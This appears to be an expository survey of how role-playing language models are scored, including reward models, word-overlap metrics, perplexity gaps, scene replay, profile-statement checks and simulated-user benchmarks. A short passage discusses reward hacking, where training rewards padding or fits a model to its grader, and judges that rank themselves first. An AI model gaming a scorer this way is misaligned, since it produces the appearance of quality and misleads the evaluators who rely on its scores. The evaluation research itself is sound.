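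The two benchmarks can give very different results. Ye and colleagues report these average scores on the Chinese tests:

| Model | CharacterEval | CharacterBench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B with role-play training | 3.29 | 3.33 |
| GPT-4o | 3.20 | 3.86 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.95 | 3.77 |

The small Qwen model ranks first on CharacterEval and last on CharacterBench. The two tests use different characters and questions, so a model might really do better on one than on the other. But CharacterEval also gave DeepSeek-R1 the highest score of any model in the study for human-likeness, 4.38, and the lowest for behaviour, 1.70. These extremes may be due to a writing style that was missing from the reward model's training data.

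### Taste and reward hacking

A reward model learns what its raters prefer, even when they prefer something other than fidelity to the character. Ding and colleagues told their annotators to rank replies by "subjective impression". Their guidelines favour replies that show empathy and encourage the user to keep talking, and allow annotators to rank a reply last if it halts the conversation. Dorcas's reply, "Lock's shut till first light. Carry her to the doctor", shows little empathy and gives the boatman little to say. A reply in which she kept the lock shut but invited him in for tea and comforted him might rank higher, and the reward model would learn to prefer it.

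CharacterJudge scores such qualities separately. For instance, it has one score for soothing the user's emotions and another for keeping to good morals even when the profile describes an immoral character. A model that played a villain faithfully should do badly on both, so an evaluator interested in fidelity should look at the scores for the character's attributes, behaviour and limits of knowledge, and ignore the overall average.

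The gap between taste and fidelity matters more when developers train a role-playing model to raise its score. Training may reinforce anything the scorer rewards, whether or not it makes the replies better, a problem known as reward hacking. Padding is a common example, and Ye and colleagues subtract points from overlong replies to prevent it.

As Zhang and colleagues did with GPT-5.1, He and colleagues used RoleRM both to guide changes to their role-playing models, also called Crab, and to grade the results. They compared seven models using five evaluators. Crab came first only under RoleRM, though it was within 0.02 points of first place under three of the other four. The training may have fitted Crab to the kind of responses RoleRM scores highly, or RoleRM may be the best of the five evaluators.

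He and colleagues also had new annotators rank replies from Crab, GPT-3.5 and Pygmalion-2-7B, another role-playing model. Crab came first in 48 per cent of cases, compared with the 33 per cent expected by chance. This is evidence of Crab's quality, but it doesn't confirm RoleRM's ranking of Crab above GPT-4, because the annotators saw no replies from GPT-4.

Training on a reward model's scores can still produce an improvement that people notice. Zhou and colleagues had CharacterGLM-6B write several replies to each message, used CharacterJudge to pick a good and a bad one, and trained the model to favour the good one. Annotators then chatted with the original and trained models side by side. They preferred the trained model's reply in 42.2 per cent of turns and the original's in 34.3 per cent, and the rest were ties. The gain is modest, but it can't be a quirk of CharacterJudge's scoring,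 because people judged the replies.

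## Scoring replies against what the character actually said

A judge that knows a character only from a profile may mark down a true detail because the profile doesn't mention it. If the source records what the character said in the same situation, the evaluator can use those words as a reference. Suppose that in the little-known novel about a lock-keeper much like Dorcas, a boatman knocks after dark and she answers, "Lock's shut till first light. Carry her to the doctor." The evaluator can then score a model's reply by how close it comes to hers.

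### Word overlap

The easiest way is to count shared words. BLEU, devised in 2002 for machine translation, measures the share of the reply's single words that also occur in the reference, and does the same for sequences of two, three and four words. It multiplies the four shares, takes the fourth root, and lowers the score if the reply is shorter than the reference. ROUGE-L comes from research on summaries. It finds the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both texts, with gaps allowed, and compares its length with the length of each text.

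Suppose two models play the lock-keeper. Model A replies, "Gate stays closed until dawn. Take the girl up the towpath." Model B replies, "Lock's open till first light. Carry her to the doctor." Ignoring punctuation, the scores are:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Single words shared | 1 of 11 | 9 of 10 |
| Two-word sequences shared | 0 of 10 | 7 of 9 |
| Three-word sequences shared | 0 of 9 | 6 of 8 |
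| Four-word sequences shared | 0 of 8 | 5 of 7 |
| BLEU | 0 | 0.78 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.10 | 0.90 |

Model A's reply gives the same decision as the lock-keeper's in much the same tone, but the only word the two replies share is "the". Model B's reply differs from hers by a single word, and that change has her break the company's rule.

*From Memory to Behavior* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a study of models that imitate social media influencers. A follower wrote, "Thanks, boss." The influencer had answered, "Because we're friends!" and the model answered, "No problem." People who knew the influencer gave the model's reply an average of 3.83 out of 5, but BLEU and ROUGE-L both gave it 0. Across all the rated replies, the Spearman correlation with human ratings was −0.01 for BLEU and −0.04 for ROUGE-L. BERTScore and BLEURT, which are designed to compare meaning as well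 as wording, reached only 0.28 and 0.02.

### The perplexity gap

Perplexity measures how surprising a model finds a text. As the model reads, it gives a probability to each token (a word or part of a word), and for a text of *n* tokens

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n).

The evaluator can feed the character's real reply to the role-playing model and use perplexity to measure the probability the model assigns to it. If every token has a probability of 0.5, the perplexity is 2, as though the model had been choosing between two equally likely tokens each time. Chen and colleagues point out in *The Oscars of AI Theater* that perplexity tests the model's probabilities directly, whereas BLEU depends on which reply the model happens to write.

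A model may also find a reply likely just because it is ordinary English. The perplexity gap reduces this problem by comparing two replies, one that fits the character and one that contradicts the profile:

gap = perplexity of the wrong reply − perplexity of the right reply.

Suppose a model playing the lock-keeper gives each word of the right reply, "Lock's shut tonight", a probability of 0.5, for a perplexity of 2. In the wrong reply, "Lock's open tonight", it gives "open" a probability of 0.0625 and the other two words 0.5 each, for a perplexity of 4. Subtracting the first perplexity from the second leaves a gap of 2. A positive gap means the model gives the right reply a higher probability.

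Song, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *BoB*, used this measure on models of the Persona-Chat era, which often contradicted their profiles. In one of their examples, the profile mentions a son in junior high school, but the model says it has no children when asked. *A Stack-Propagation Framework for Low-Resource Personalized Dialogue Generation* (2024) uses the same measure, on the reasoning that a model that understands its persona well should assign a lower probability to contradictions.

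A model can find words that contradict its persona more predictable than words that match it. *Will I Sound Like Me?* (2020) examined cases in which a model had picked a reply that contradicted its persona. The contradictory words had an average perplexity of 106.7, compared with 280.1 for the matching words in the correct replies. The researchers concluded that the model was behaving like a plain language model and largely ignoring the persona.

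Chen and colleagues consider the perplexity gap the only reference-based measure that can assess role-playing objectively and accurately. They add that it depends on a carefully prepared set of right and wrong replies. It has other limits too:

- The evaluator needs the probability of every token in a reply that somebody else wrote. Open models supply this, but companies that sell access to closed models usually don't.
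- A raw gap is hard to compare between models. Perplexities of 200 and 180 give a gap of 20, and perplexities of 4 and 2 give a gap of only 2, although the second model distinguishes the replies much more sharply. Dividing one perplexity by the other avoids this.
- The wrong reply may simply use rarer words. The evaluator can check by measuring the gap again without the profile. If it hardly changes, the model's preference has little to do with the character.

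Even a large gap shows only that the model ranks one prepared reply above another. When it writes freely, it may produce a reply worse than either.

### Replaying a scene

A judge can accept Model A's wording and still notice that Model B opens the lock. Wang and colleagues built the test in *CoSER* on this ability. They call it "given-circumstance acting", after a method for training stage actors, and it has four steps:

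1. The evaluator takes a conversation from the last tenth of a book. There are 200 of these, half from books that the researchers used to train their own models and half from other books.
2. The model under test plays every character in the scene. Each character receives the setting, the profiles of those present and a private motivation, and can't see the others' thoughts.
3. CoSER-70B chooses who speaks next, and GPT-4o describes events in the surroundings. The scene ends when CoSER-70B closes it or after 20 turns.
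4. GPT-4o, as the judge, reads the new scene alongside the original conversation and a summary of the plot. It lists the flaws and gives each a severity from 1 (minor) to 5 (severe).

The judge repeats the last step for four qualities. Character fidelity covers language, knowledge, personality and relationships. Storyline consistency is about whether the characters react as they did in the original. The other two are how human the characters seem and how well the scene develops. For each quality,

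score = 100 − 5 × total severity + 1.5 × number of messages.

Suppose the judge finds three flaws in a 12-message scene. The lock-keeper calls the boatman "my dear" (severity 2), says her husband died saving a child when in the novel he fell in drunk (severity 3), and opens the lock (severity 4). The total severity is 9, so the score is 100 − 45 + 18 = 73.

The last term corrects for length, because a longer scene gives the judge more chances to find flaws. In 1,200 test scenes, the uncorrected score fell by about 1.6 points with each extra round. A flat bonus of 1.5 points per message suits the average model, but it also rewards padding. If the lock-keeper and the boatman exchanged eight more harmless remarks, the score would rise from 73 to 85. The published formula also has no upper limit, so a 20-message scene with one minor flaw would score 125. An appendix to the paper leaves out the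 multiplication by 5, so anyone repeating the test should check the researchers' code.

Changing one flaw's severity by one grade moves a scene's score by 5 points, more than the gap between most of the leading models. Averaging over 200 scenes reduces this problem, but the score for one scene means little by itself. The score also doesn't show which character went wrong. Since the same model plays everyone, a badly played boatman can say things to the lock-keeper that she never had to answer in the book.

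### Results and agreement with people

The table shows results for five of the models. The figure after ± is the spread over three runs, and BLEU is multiplied by 100.

| Model | Character fidelity | Average of four qualities | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 48.95 ± 1.73 | 59.95 ± 0.50 | 5.90 ± 0.16 |
| CoSER-70B | 48.75 ± 1.43 | 59.06 ± 0.22 | 10.10 ± 0.04 |
| CoSER-8B | 46.90 ± 2.06 | 56.45 ± 0.56 | 9.40 ± 0.18 |
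| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 45.69 ± 1.80 | 57.22 ± 0.95 | 5.17 ± 0.12 |
| GPT-3.5 | 42.29 ± 1.47 | 54.18 ± 0.63 | 4.58 ± 0.11 |

GPT-4o leads CoSER-70B by 0.20 points on character fidelity, but both models' scores vary by well over a point between runs, so this gap doesn't show which one is more faithful. On BLEU, CoSER-70B leads by 4.2 points, and the scores barely change between runs.

Part of that lead probably comes from style. CoSER-70B learned from dialogue in novels, so its replies sound more like that dialogue. The BLEU lead shrank to 1.1 points when Wang and colleagues started every scene with its first three original messages, which gave all the models a sample of the book's style.

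Human raters strongly preferred CoSER-70B to GPT-4o, so on this pair BLEU was closer to their opinion than the judge was. To compare the scoring methods more generally, the researchers checked how often each method gave the higher score to the model that human raters preferred, across pairs of models that weren't nearly tied. Random guessing would agree with the raters half the time.

| Scoring method | Agreement with human raters |
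|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 with the original scene | 77.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 without it | 77.2% |
| BLEU | 75.3% |
| ROUGE-L | 72.0% |
| GPT-4o with the original scene | 68.6% |
| GPT-4o without it | 64.3% |

BLEU did much better here than in the influencer study. One likely reason is that a whole scene provides far more text to compare, while two short replies can easily have no words in common. The human raters could also see the original conversation, which may have led them to reward resemblance to it. The evidence is fairly limited, since it comes from three people who scored 20 scenes each. BLEU would also be a poor training target, because a model could raise its score by copying the book's phrasing while getting the decisions wrong, as Model B does.

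Without the original scene, GPT-4o scored 4.3 percentage points lower as a judge, and DeepSeek-R1 only 0.3 points lower. Replacing GPT-4o with DeepSeek-R1 raised the score by 8.9 points, so the choice of judge mattered more than the reference in this test. But the scenes come from a Goodreads list of best-loved books, including the Harry Potter novels and *Pride and Prejudice*. DeepSeek-R1 may already have known many of these characters. If so, the result is weak evidence of how much a reference helps when the character is obscure.

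Giving the judge the original dialogue also didn't remove its apparent favouritism. When GPT-4o judged seven models, it ranked itself first. DeepSeek-R1, given the same originals, ranked GPT-4o third, behind Claude 3.5 Sonnet and CoSER-70B. Human raters also ranked GPT-4o third.

In a separate experiment, DeepSeek-R1 scored 100 original scenes from the books without being told that they were the originals. They averaged 85.1, higher than the 76.2 for GPT-4o's versions, but the judge still found flaws in the originals. Some of these flaws may have concerned the storyline, but any that concerned fidelity must have been mistakes, since the characters in the original scenes can't be out of character.

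### A different reference for each phase

CoSER compares a scene with one moment in the book. *ArcANE* tests whether a model changes as the character does. It asks the same question at several phases of the story, with a separate reference for each. In one question, a former bully gets in touch with Harry Potter ten years later and asks for help. Harry as he is early in the series should refuse, as he is in the middle should hesitate, and as he is towards the end should agree.

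A language model reads each novel chapter by chapter and proposes ways the character develops, such as Harry's move from wanting to punish people to forgiving them. For the test novels, human annotators checked these proposals and kept 205 of 223. They rejected one from *The Count of Monte Cristo* because it wrongly stated that Edmond Dantès and Fernand Mondego never meet directly.

The language model also writes ArcANE's references, each an action and a short thought. Some questions use a scene from the novel, but others put the character in a new situation, in the same world or another era, for which the author never wrote a reply. Most of the references are therefore interpretations, unlike the dialogue in CoSER.

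The judge, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, gives each phase three scores from 1 to 100, for whether the action matches the reference, whether the reasoning matches it, and whether the action would follow from the reference's reasoning. The judge's instructions describe the reference as an anchor, so a reply that reaches the same behaviour by another route gets partial credit. A fourth score measures whether the answers change across all phases in the right direction and by the right amount.

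The researchers tested this fourth score by putting the answers in reverse order. The score fell from 53.5 to 30.5 for a model they had trained on similar material, but only from 54.5 to 48.2 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. If a model's answers score nearly as well in reverse, its character probably changes very little over the story. The original scores didn't reveal this difference between the two models because they were almost the same.

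In the main experiment, six models did best when the prompt included ArcANE's account of the character's development up to that point. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 62.4 overall with this account and 57.7 with the best alternative, which combined chapter summaries with passages from the book. But the same language-model pipeline had produced both the account and the references, so the prompt gave the model material from the same source as the answers it was scored against.

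The gains for different kinds of question fit this worry. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, ArcANE's account added 0.5 points on scenes from the novel, 5.2 on new situations in the novel's world and 7.7 on situations outside it. The researchers explain that passages from the book already help with scenes from the book, so the account has less to add there. That is plausible, but the gain is also largest where the reference depends most on the pipeline's interpretation. References written by independent readers would help separate the two explanations.

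Three annotators also checked the judge's verdicts on 70 questions, and a majority found 87.1 per cent of them plausible. When the annotators rescored 50 answers, their average scores had a correlation of 0.96 with the judge's. However, they started from the judge's scores and adjusted them, so the correlation is weaker evidence of agreement than if they had scored the answers independently.

### References for people the judge doesn't know

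Peng and colleagues studied six influencers on an investment forum in Taiwan. General-purpose judges are unlikely to know these people, but the forum holds thousands of their real replies. To imitate the influencers, the researchers' SIBPersona method uses a language model to turn old replies into three kinds of notes: facts, speaking habits and reactions. Each reaction note describes a situation, how the influencer felt and what they did next. When a new comment arrives, SIBPersona looks up the most relevant notes and writes a reply.

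The judge, GPT-4.1, reads the influencer's profile, their real reply to the comment, and a representative selection of notes, such as 8 of one influencer's 111 notes on speaking style. It lists flaws with severities from 1 to 5, as in CoSER, and subtracts five times the total severity from 100. The researchers left out CoSER's length correction because the replies are so short.

To check the judge, the researchers recruited nine people who had worked with one of the influencers for several years. For each of ten comments, these people ranked the real reply and two imitations by how much they sounded like the influencer. The researchers excluded six people as unreliable because they ranked the real reply last more than 30 per cent of the time. The remaining three rated 90 generated replies to 30 comments. Averaged over facts, style and reactions, their ratings had a Pearson correlation of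 0.561 with the judge's scores.

This is moderate agreement, but several details weaken it:

- The filter kept the people who tended to favour the real reply, which the judge was also using as its standard. The excluded raters might have agreed with the judge less.
- The 90 replies came from three methods, and one of them, IMPersona, was clearly worse. Its replies were often long and over-explained, while the influencers usually wrote a few words. A judge could get a fair correlation by noticing this difference alone.
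- The correlation was 0.576 for speaking style but only 0.289 for reactions, the part of SIBPersona that the researchers present as new.

The human ratings also differ from the judge's scores on whether SIBPersona is an improvement. The table compares it with plain retrieval, which puts similar old comments and replies into the prompt. All figures are for the same influencer, but the judge scored all 98 test comments, while human raters scored only 30.

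| | SIBPersona | Plain retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Human rating, overall (out of 5) | 3.68 | 3.67 |
| Human rating, speaking style | 3.64 | 3.72 |
| Human rating, reactions | 3.62 | 3.62 |
| Judge's score, speaking style (out of 100) | 60.05 | 55.10 |
| Judge's score, reactions | 70.71 | 66.33 |

The judge preferred SIBPersona by more than four points on both style and reactions. Human raters saw no difference in reactions and slightly preferred plain retrieval on style. Peng and colleagues suggest that the human test was too small to pick up fine differences. With three raters and 30 comments, it may have missed a modest improvement.

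Another possibility is that the judge's references favour SIBPersona, because they are notes from the same extraction process as the notes in SIBPersona's prompt. The two sets describe different replies but use the same categories and similar wording. A reply based on a note such as "responds to praise with a joke" may therefore look right to a judge that has a similar note, even if people who know the influencer hear no difference.

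SIBPersona still ranked first after the researchers removed the few cases where the judge's notes came from the replies under test. It also ranked first when the notes came from older replies. Both checks used notes from the same extraction process, so neither rules out this kind of bias.

A third check gives more direct evidence that the notes help the judge recognise a good imitation, at least by the standards of these three raters. When the judge read raw comments and replies as its representative records instead of notes, its correlation with the human ratings fell to 0.355. To find out whether the notes also give SIBPersona an advantage, an evaluator could rank the methods again using notes written by a person who knows the influencer.

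### The case for references

A judge with a reference doesn't need to know the character. If the lock-keeper's husband fell into the canal drunk, the judge can read that in the novel and won't reward a reply that invents a more touching story. A reference also helps when a character acts in a way that doesn't fit a summary of them. In one CoSER scene, Cersei Lannister from *A Song of Ice and Fire* suppresses her anger. CoSER-70B reproduced her restraint, while GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet played her as openly arrogant. A judge with only a profile that called her proud might well have preferred the stereotype, much as judges in *PersonaEval* failed to recognise Ron Weasley when he spoke calmly.

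The drop of 0.3 points for DeepSeek-R1 suggests that strong judges already have information about the characters, but that result comes from famous books. A judge has no such information about a private person or a character in an obscure novel.

The judge can also point to a specific error, such as "She opens the lock, but in the novel she keeps it shut," which any reader can check. Severity ratings are harder to check. One judge might rate the open lock a 3 and another a 5, which changes the score by 10 points. The list of flaws is therefore better evidence than the total, and an evaluator should publish both.

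### The case against references

The main objection is that the real reply is only one of many faithful ones. In the influencer study, even the three raters who passed the filter ranked SIBPersona's replies as highly as the real ones on average. If people who know the influencer find both equally convincing, a scorer that penalizes every difference from the real reply is too strict.

Defenders of references can answer that a judge should compare a reply's decision and manner with the character's, and accept different words. An evaluator can test this by giving the judge the lock-keeper's real reply and having it score both models. The judge should find little or nothing wrong with Model A's "Gate stays closed until dawn" and should assign a high severity to Model B's reply, in which the lock-keeper opens the lock. If it penalises both, it is marking replies down for using different words.

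This answer works less well when a faithful reply involves a different decision. If the lock-keeper had questioned the boatman before sending him away, the scene would have gone differently. CoSER treats deviation from the original conversation as a flaw under storyline consistency. On that measure, the small model Mistral-7B scored 59.90, slightly above CoSER-70B's 58.66, although its characters seemed far less human (40.00 compared with 53.33). A model can evidently follow the plot without playing the character well, so an evaluator interested in fidelity should keep the two scores separate.

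Some real replies also reveal very little about the character. When a follower suggested buying an AI laptop, one influencer answered that they already had a laptop and were used to a desktop computer. Almost anyone might have written that, so a model could match the reply without capturing the influencer, or write something different and still be in character. It helps to also give the judge representative records, which show how the influencer usually writes.

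Even with such records, some cases remain unclear. When a follower accused an influencer of hindsight, the influencer replied that the follower didn't need to read the post. SIBPersona's reply was that the influencer would feel better when the follower lost money on shares. Both replies are sarcastic, but the second is crueller. The real reply doesn't show whether this influencer would ever be that cruel, though somebody who knows them might be able to tell.

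Finally, a character like Dorcas has no real replies, and any that a writer composed for her would be just one reading of her five lines, so it is safer to check the model's reply against the profile itself.

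## Checking every statement in the profile during a conversation

Dorcas's profile contains definite claims, and an evaluator can check a model against each of them. The first step is to split the profile into statements that contain one fact each, such as "Dorcas keeps the lock shut after dusk" and "Amos owes Dorcas four pounds". The five lines of her profile yield nearly twenty such statements.

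No sensible reply could mention every statement in the profile. Dorcas would sound absurd if she answered the boatman's knock by giving her age, her brother's debt and the year her husband drowned. The evaluator therefore has to separate the statements a reply should use from those it only has to avoid contradicting.

### The active–passive constraint score

Peng and Shang (2024), in *Quantifying and Optimizing Global Faithfulness in Persona-driven Role-playing*, turned this distinction into a formula. If a statement is relevant to the user's question, it is "active", and the reply should follow from it. If it is irrelevant, it is "passive", and the reply only has to avoid contradicting it. The score for one statement is

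score = R × F + (1 − R) × (1 − C),

where R is the probability that the statement is relevant to the question, F the probability that the reply follows from the statement, and C the probability that the reply contradicts it. The active–passive constraint (APC) score is the sum over all statements. It estimates how many of them the reply satisfies.

Suppose the boatman asks Dorcas to open the lock. The table shows how two replies score on three statements, using invented probabilities. The refusal is "Lock's shut till first light. Carry her to the doctor", and the joke is the reply with "my darling" and the penicillin.

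| Statement | R | Refusal: F | Refusal: C | Refusal: score | Joke: F | Joke: C | Joke: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She keeps the lock shut after dusk | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.82 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| She uses no endearments | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Amos owes her four pounds | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Total | | | | 2.72 | | | 1.00 |

A reply unrelated to all the statements, such as "Who's there?", would score 0.1 + 0.9 + 1 = 2.0, because it contradicts nothing. With a long profile, nearly every reply would get a high total. Peng and Shang therefore subtract the score of a completely neutral reply, which leaves 0.72 for the refusal, 0 for "Who's there?" and −1.00 for the joke.

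Oddly, the formula rewards a reply for using a relevant statement but penalizes it barely more for contradicting that statement than for ignoring it. On the first statement, "Who's there?" scores 0.1 and the joke scores 0, so Dorcas loses only 0.1 more by opening the lock than by not mentioning it. By contrast, calling the boatman "darling" lowers her score by 0.9.

### Comparison with human ratings

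Peng and Shang estimated the probabilities with GPT-4 and with two small classifiers trained on GPT-4's labels. They tested the score on three invented characters: Alice, an introverted guitarist; Bob, a rigorous professor; and Eve, a secretive spy. Human raters memorised each character's statements and marked replies to ten questions on a scale of 0 to 10. For comparison, GPT-4 also gave each reply a single overall mark, using the raters' criteria. The table shows the Spearman correlation with the human marks across seven ways of building a role-playing model.

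| | Alice (8 statements) | Bob (19) | Eve (30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| APC score, GPT-4 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Overall mark, GPT-4 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| APC score, small classifiers | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Overall mark, small classifier | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.55 |

Unlike the APC score, the overall mark gets less reliable as the profile grows. Peng and Shang found that GPT-4 tended to give a high overall mark once a reply contained some correct information, and to overlook omissions and contradictions.

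These correlations are weaker evidence than they seem. Each rests on only seven averages. Swapping two neighbours in a list of seven lowers the correlation by about 0.04, so the two GPT-4 methods differ by roughly one swap for Alice. One of the seven models never received the profile, and the raters gave it 2.0 or less while every other model got at least 4.6, so any reasonable measure would have put it last. The raters' scale also penalised missing and incorrect information, the same faults the APC score counts, so the result doesn't show whether the score detects a wrong voice.

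The formula has a deeper problem with characters who keep secrets, such as Eve. Her profile says that she works for a spy agency and hides this behind a public identity as a cybersecurity consultant. If a stranger asks what she does for a living, the statement about the agency is clearly relevant, so the formula rewards her for revealing it, even though a faithful Eve would lie.

The score also depends on what the profile includes. When Peng and Shang had a model play Spartacus, it recommended books on the programming language C++ until they added a statement to the profile that he knew nothing of modern technology. They considered both versions of the character faithful to the profiles they were given.

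*Spotting Out-of-Character Behavior* (2025) splits the reply, instead of the profile, into small parts and scores them for accuracy and internal consistency. This can catch one bad sentence in a long, mostly faithful answer. But if the answer never mentions Amos, this method can't show whether the model would get him wrong.

A single reply leaves most of a profile untested under either method. Peng and Shang's profile of Julius Caesar had 498 statements, and their best model averaged 6.4 on the adjusted score, meaning that an average reply used about six more statements than it contradicted. Testing the rest takes many questions, and the evaluator has to ask them as a conversation to also test whether the character stays consistent over time.

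### Simulated users

People rarely have time to hold hundreds of test conversations, so researchers have another language model play the user. In *PingPong*, Gusev gives the role-playing model only the character's description and the simulated user only a situation, such as trying to convince the character that it is a bot. Separate judges then score every turn.

In the first version, Claude 3.5 Sonnet both wrote the user's messages and scored the replies. Gusev split the jobs between models for three reasons. Real users often haven't read the full profile, writing simple questions doesn't require an expensive model, and a questioner benefits from more randomness than a judge does. In the second version, GPT-4o Mini asks the questions, and the final score is the average of the scores from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o.

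Testing a model this way takes 64 conversations and costs less than $3. The two judges' averaged scores for staying in character had a Spearman correlation with human ratings of 0.46 in English and 0.44 in Russian, slightly higher than either judge achieved alone. Part of the disagreement comes from the human raters, whose agreement with each other on the combined scores was only 0.25 in English and 0.34 in Russian, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

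*RMTBench* (Xiang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) bases its conversations on the user's motives. Its simulated users are curious about the character, try to make it admit to being an AI, want help that suits its expertise, expect it to remember their preferences, or provoke it with sensitive topics. The benchmark has 80 characters and 8,156 user messages, which Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote in advance.

The conversation history contains the tested model's own earlier replies, which affect its later scores. When Xiang and colleagues filled the history with replies from ChatGPT-4o instead, the scores of five models rose by about 4 points out of 100 on average. Weak models gained the most, probably because they could copy the good examples. Some models also got worse as the conversation went on. Qwen2.5-7B's average score fell from 74.4 in the first round to 57.2 in the twenty-eighth, while ChatGPT-4o's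 rose from 77.4 to 79.7.

Messages written in advance make the test repeatable, but they don't change with the character's replies. If Dorcas keeps the lock shut, the boatman's next line may still thank her for opening it.

*Beyond Borrowed Histories* uses simulators that can respond, each trained on one real person's messages. Five volunteers each wrote about 1,000 messages to role-playing characters. A judge then saw a real message alongside a simulated one and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated message 56 per cent of the time, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. A general-purpose model prompted to act as the user fooled the judge only 18 per cent of the time.

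The same study measured how much an inherited conversation affects the score. The researchers took five real conversations, kept the events and the user's messages, and rewrote the character's side in a better and a worse style. Four models then continued both versions. On a five-point scale, they averaged 0.21 points above the original replies after the better version and 0.13 below them after the worse one. The gap between the two versions, about a third of a point, is the cleaner measure because the original replies did not come from these four models. The gap ranged from 0.10 for GPT-5.1 to 0.57 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, so an inherited conversation can favour one model over another.

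The study's personalised scores measure how much each user would enjoy the conversation, so they are less useful for testing fidelity. Four different models scored highest for at least one of the five users, although the models all played the same ten characters.

None of these simulated users tries to work through the profile.

### A user with a checklist

*TRACE BENCH* gives the simulated user a fixed checklist of things to test. A language-model pipeline writes a checklist from each profile, and the researchers check it automatically and by hand. The simulated user can see the profile and the checklist but must never mention them. It also has its own identity and goal, and it steers the conversation towards items it hasn't tested yet. In the main experiments, Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B plays the simulated user.

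For Dorcas, part of the checklist might look like this:

| Checklist item | How the boatman brings it up | A reply that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the lock shut after dusk, even at a cost | Offers her a sovereign, then says the girl is getting worse | "Just this once, then." |
| Uses no endearments | Calls her "love" | "Mind the step, dear." |
| Has not spoken to Amos for two years | Says he works with Amos | "He was here on Sunday." |
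| Has never been more than twenty miles from Thornley | Asks if she prefers London | "I do miss the theatres." |

The simulated user updates the status of each item during the conversation. An item starts as pending, may move to in progress, and ends as completed, failed or abandoned. The simulated user must support each verdict with evidence from the conversation, so a reader can look up the reply it is based on. It can abandon an item only if the item can't be tested fairly in the scene, and it can't end the conversation until every item has a final status.

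One mistake fails an item for good, even if the model had already passed it. If Dorcas refuses the boatman five times and opens the lock on the sixth, the item fails. Crab, the role-playing model by He and colleagues, lost 73 items this way, compared with four for Google's Gemma-4-31B.

The published example is Mateo Vilar, an accounting director at the port of Barcelona. His distant cousin Lucía wants him to release a shipment today and deal with the tax later. She changes a figure while hurrying him, which tests whether he notices small discrepancies. She also appeals to their relationship, which tests whether he keeps work and family apart.

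The full benchmark has 200 such cases with 5,498 checklist items, and the researchers used it to test 26 models. The fidelity score is the share of profile items completed. The overall score is a poorer guide to whether a model stays in character, because fidelity makes up only 45 per cent of it. The rest comes from language quality, reply length, variety and memory for facts the user mentions.

After the first round, the researchers studied the failures and wrote more targeted instructions for the simulated user, but kept the profiles and requirements the same. The table shows the results for some of the models.

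| Model | Items completed | Items completed, harder questioning | Overall rank, first round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 95.46% | 90.73% | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 94.42% | 90.78% | 2 |
| GLM-5 | 93.94% | 91.11% | 11 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 94.53% | 88.43% | 12 |
| CoSER-70B | 83.19% | 74.44% | 17 |
| Crab | 56.60% | 47.99% | 24 |
| CoSER-8B | 53.47% | 45.16% | 26 |

Qwen3.5-27B had the fourth-highest fidelity score but came twelfth overall, mainly because many of its replies fell outside the preferred length.

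All 26 models completed fewer items under the harder questioning, by an average of 8.48 percentage points. A completed item therefore shows only that the model withstood this particular user's questions. GLM-5 rose from joint eighth to first on fidelity, so the order of the best models depends on how hard the questioning is. Stricter marking may also explain some of the drop, since the new instructions told the simulated user what should count as a pass or a fail.

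### Repeat runs and other simulated users

The researchers ran the test three times on each of six models. The models' ranking never changed, and the standard deviation of the overall score was 1.34 points for one model and below 0.6 for the others. The ranking also stayed the same when they replaced the model simulating the user with Qwen3.5-27B and, separately, with Gemma-4-31B.

The scores moved more. All six models scored higher when Gemma played the user than when Qwen3.6-27B did, and Ministral-3-14B rose from 77.84 to 83.62. Scores obtained with different simulated users are therefore not comparable.

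The stable order is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the six models' scores spanned nearly 30 points, while the top ten in the full ranking are within about three points of each other. The checks support using *TRACE BENCH* to separate good models from poor ones, but they don't show that it can rank the top models.

### Steered conversations and free chats

The main argument for steering comes from a comparison with the 95 free chats from MiniMax's benchmark. The researchers made checklists for the same characters, with 1,112 items in total, and had Qwen3.6-27B mark which items came up in the published chats. They then had Qwen hold new, steered conversations with the same MiniMax model. An item counts as covered whether the model passed or failed it.

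| Messages so far | Covered in free chats | Covered in steered conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 58.00% | 84.44% |
| 47 | 65.29% | 99.10% |
| 65 | 69.06% | 99.91% |
| 102 | 73.74% | (all had ended) |

The steered conversations covered more items in less time and exposed more faults. The model failed 185 of the 1,111 items they covered (17 per cent), compared with 24 of 820 (3 per cent) in the free chats.

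The comparison strongly favours steering, though, because it uses *TRACE BENCH*'s own checklist. The benchmark's simulated user can see the list and has to settle every item before it can stop, so coverage near 100 per cent is largely a result of the stopping rule. It shows that the procedure works as designed, but not that the list contains everything important about the character.

The free chats also had a different purpose, which was to find faults in the replies. MiniMax argues that clearly wrong replies are much easier to identify than good ones, because what makes a reply good is subjective. Its judges therefore look for problems such as repetition, confusion about who is who, and speaking on the user's behalf. According to the description of *role play bench*, the released chats are only part of the full benchmark and lean towards casual conversation. The user can be very passive.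 In the English examples, the user starts by just looking at the character.

A more curious user would probably have covered more without seeing a checklist. The 73.74 per cent therefore applies only to these chats, and free conversation in general may do better or worse. To measure the effect of steering, an evaluator could run the same simulated user twice, once with the checklist and once without.

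### When the questioner is also the marker

Gusev separated the questioner from the judge, but *TRACE BENCH* combines them again. This is practical because the simulated user needs to know which items are still open. But the simulated user may settle doubtful items too quickly, since it can't finish until they are settled. After asking a question meant to trip up the character, it may also be too quick to judge that the character failed.

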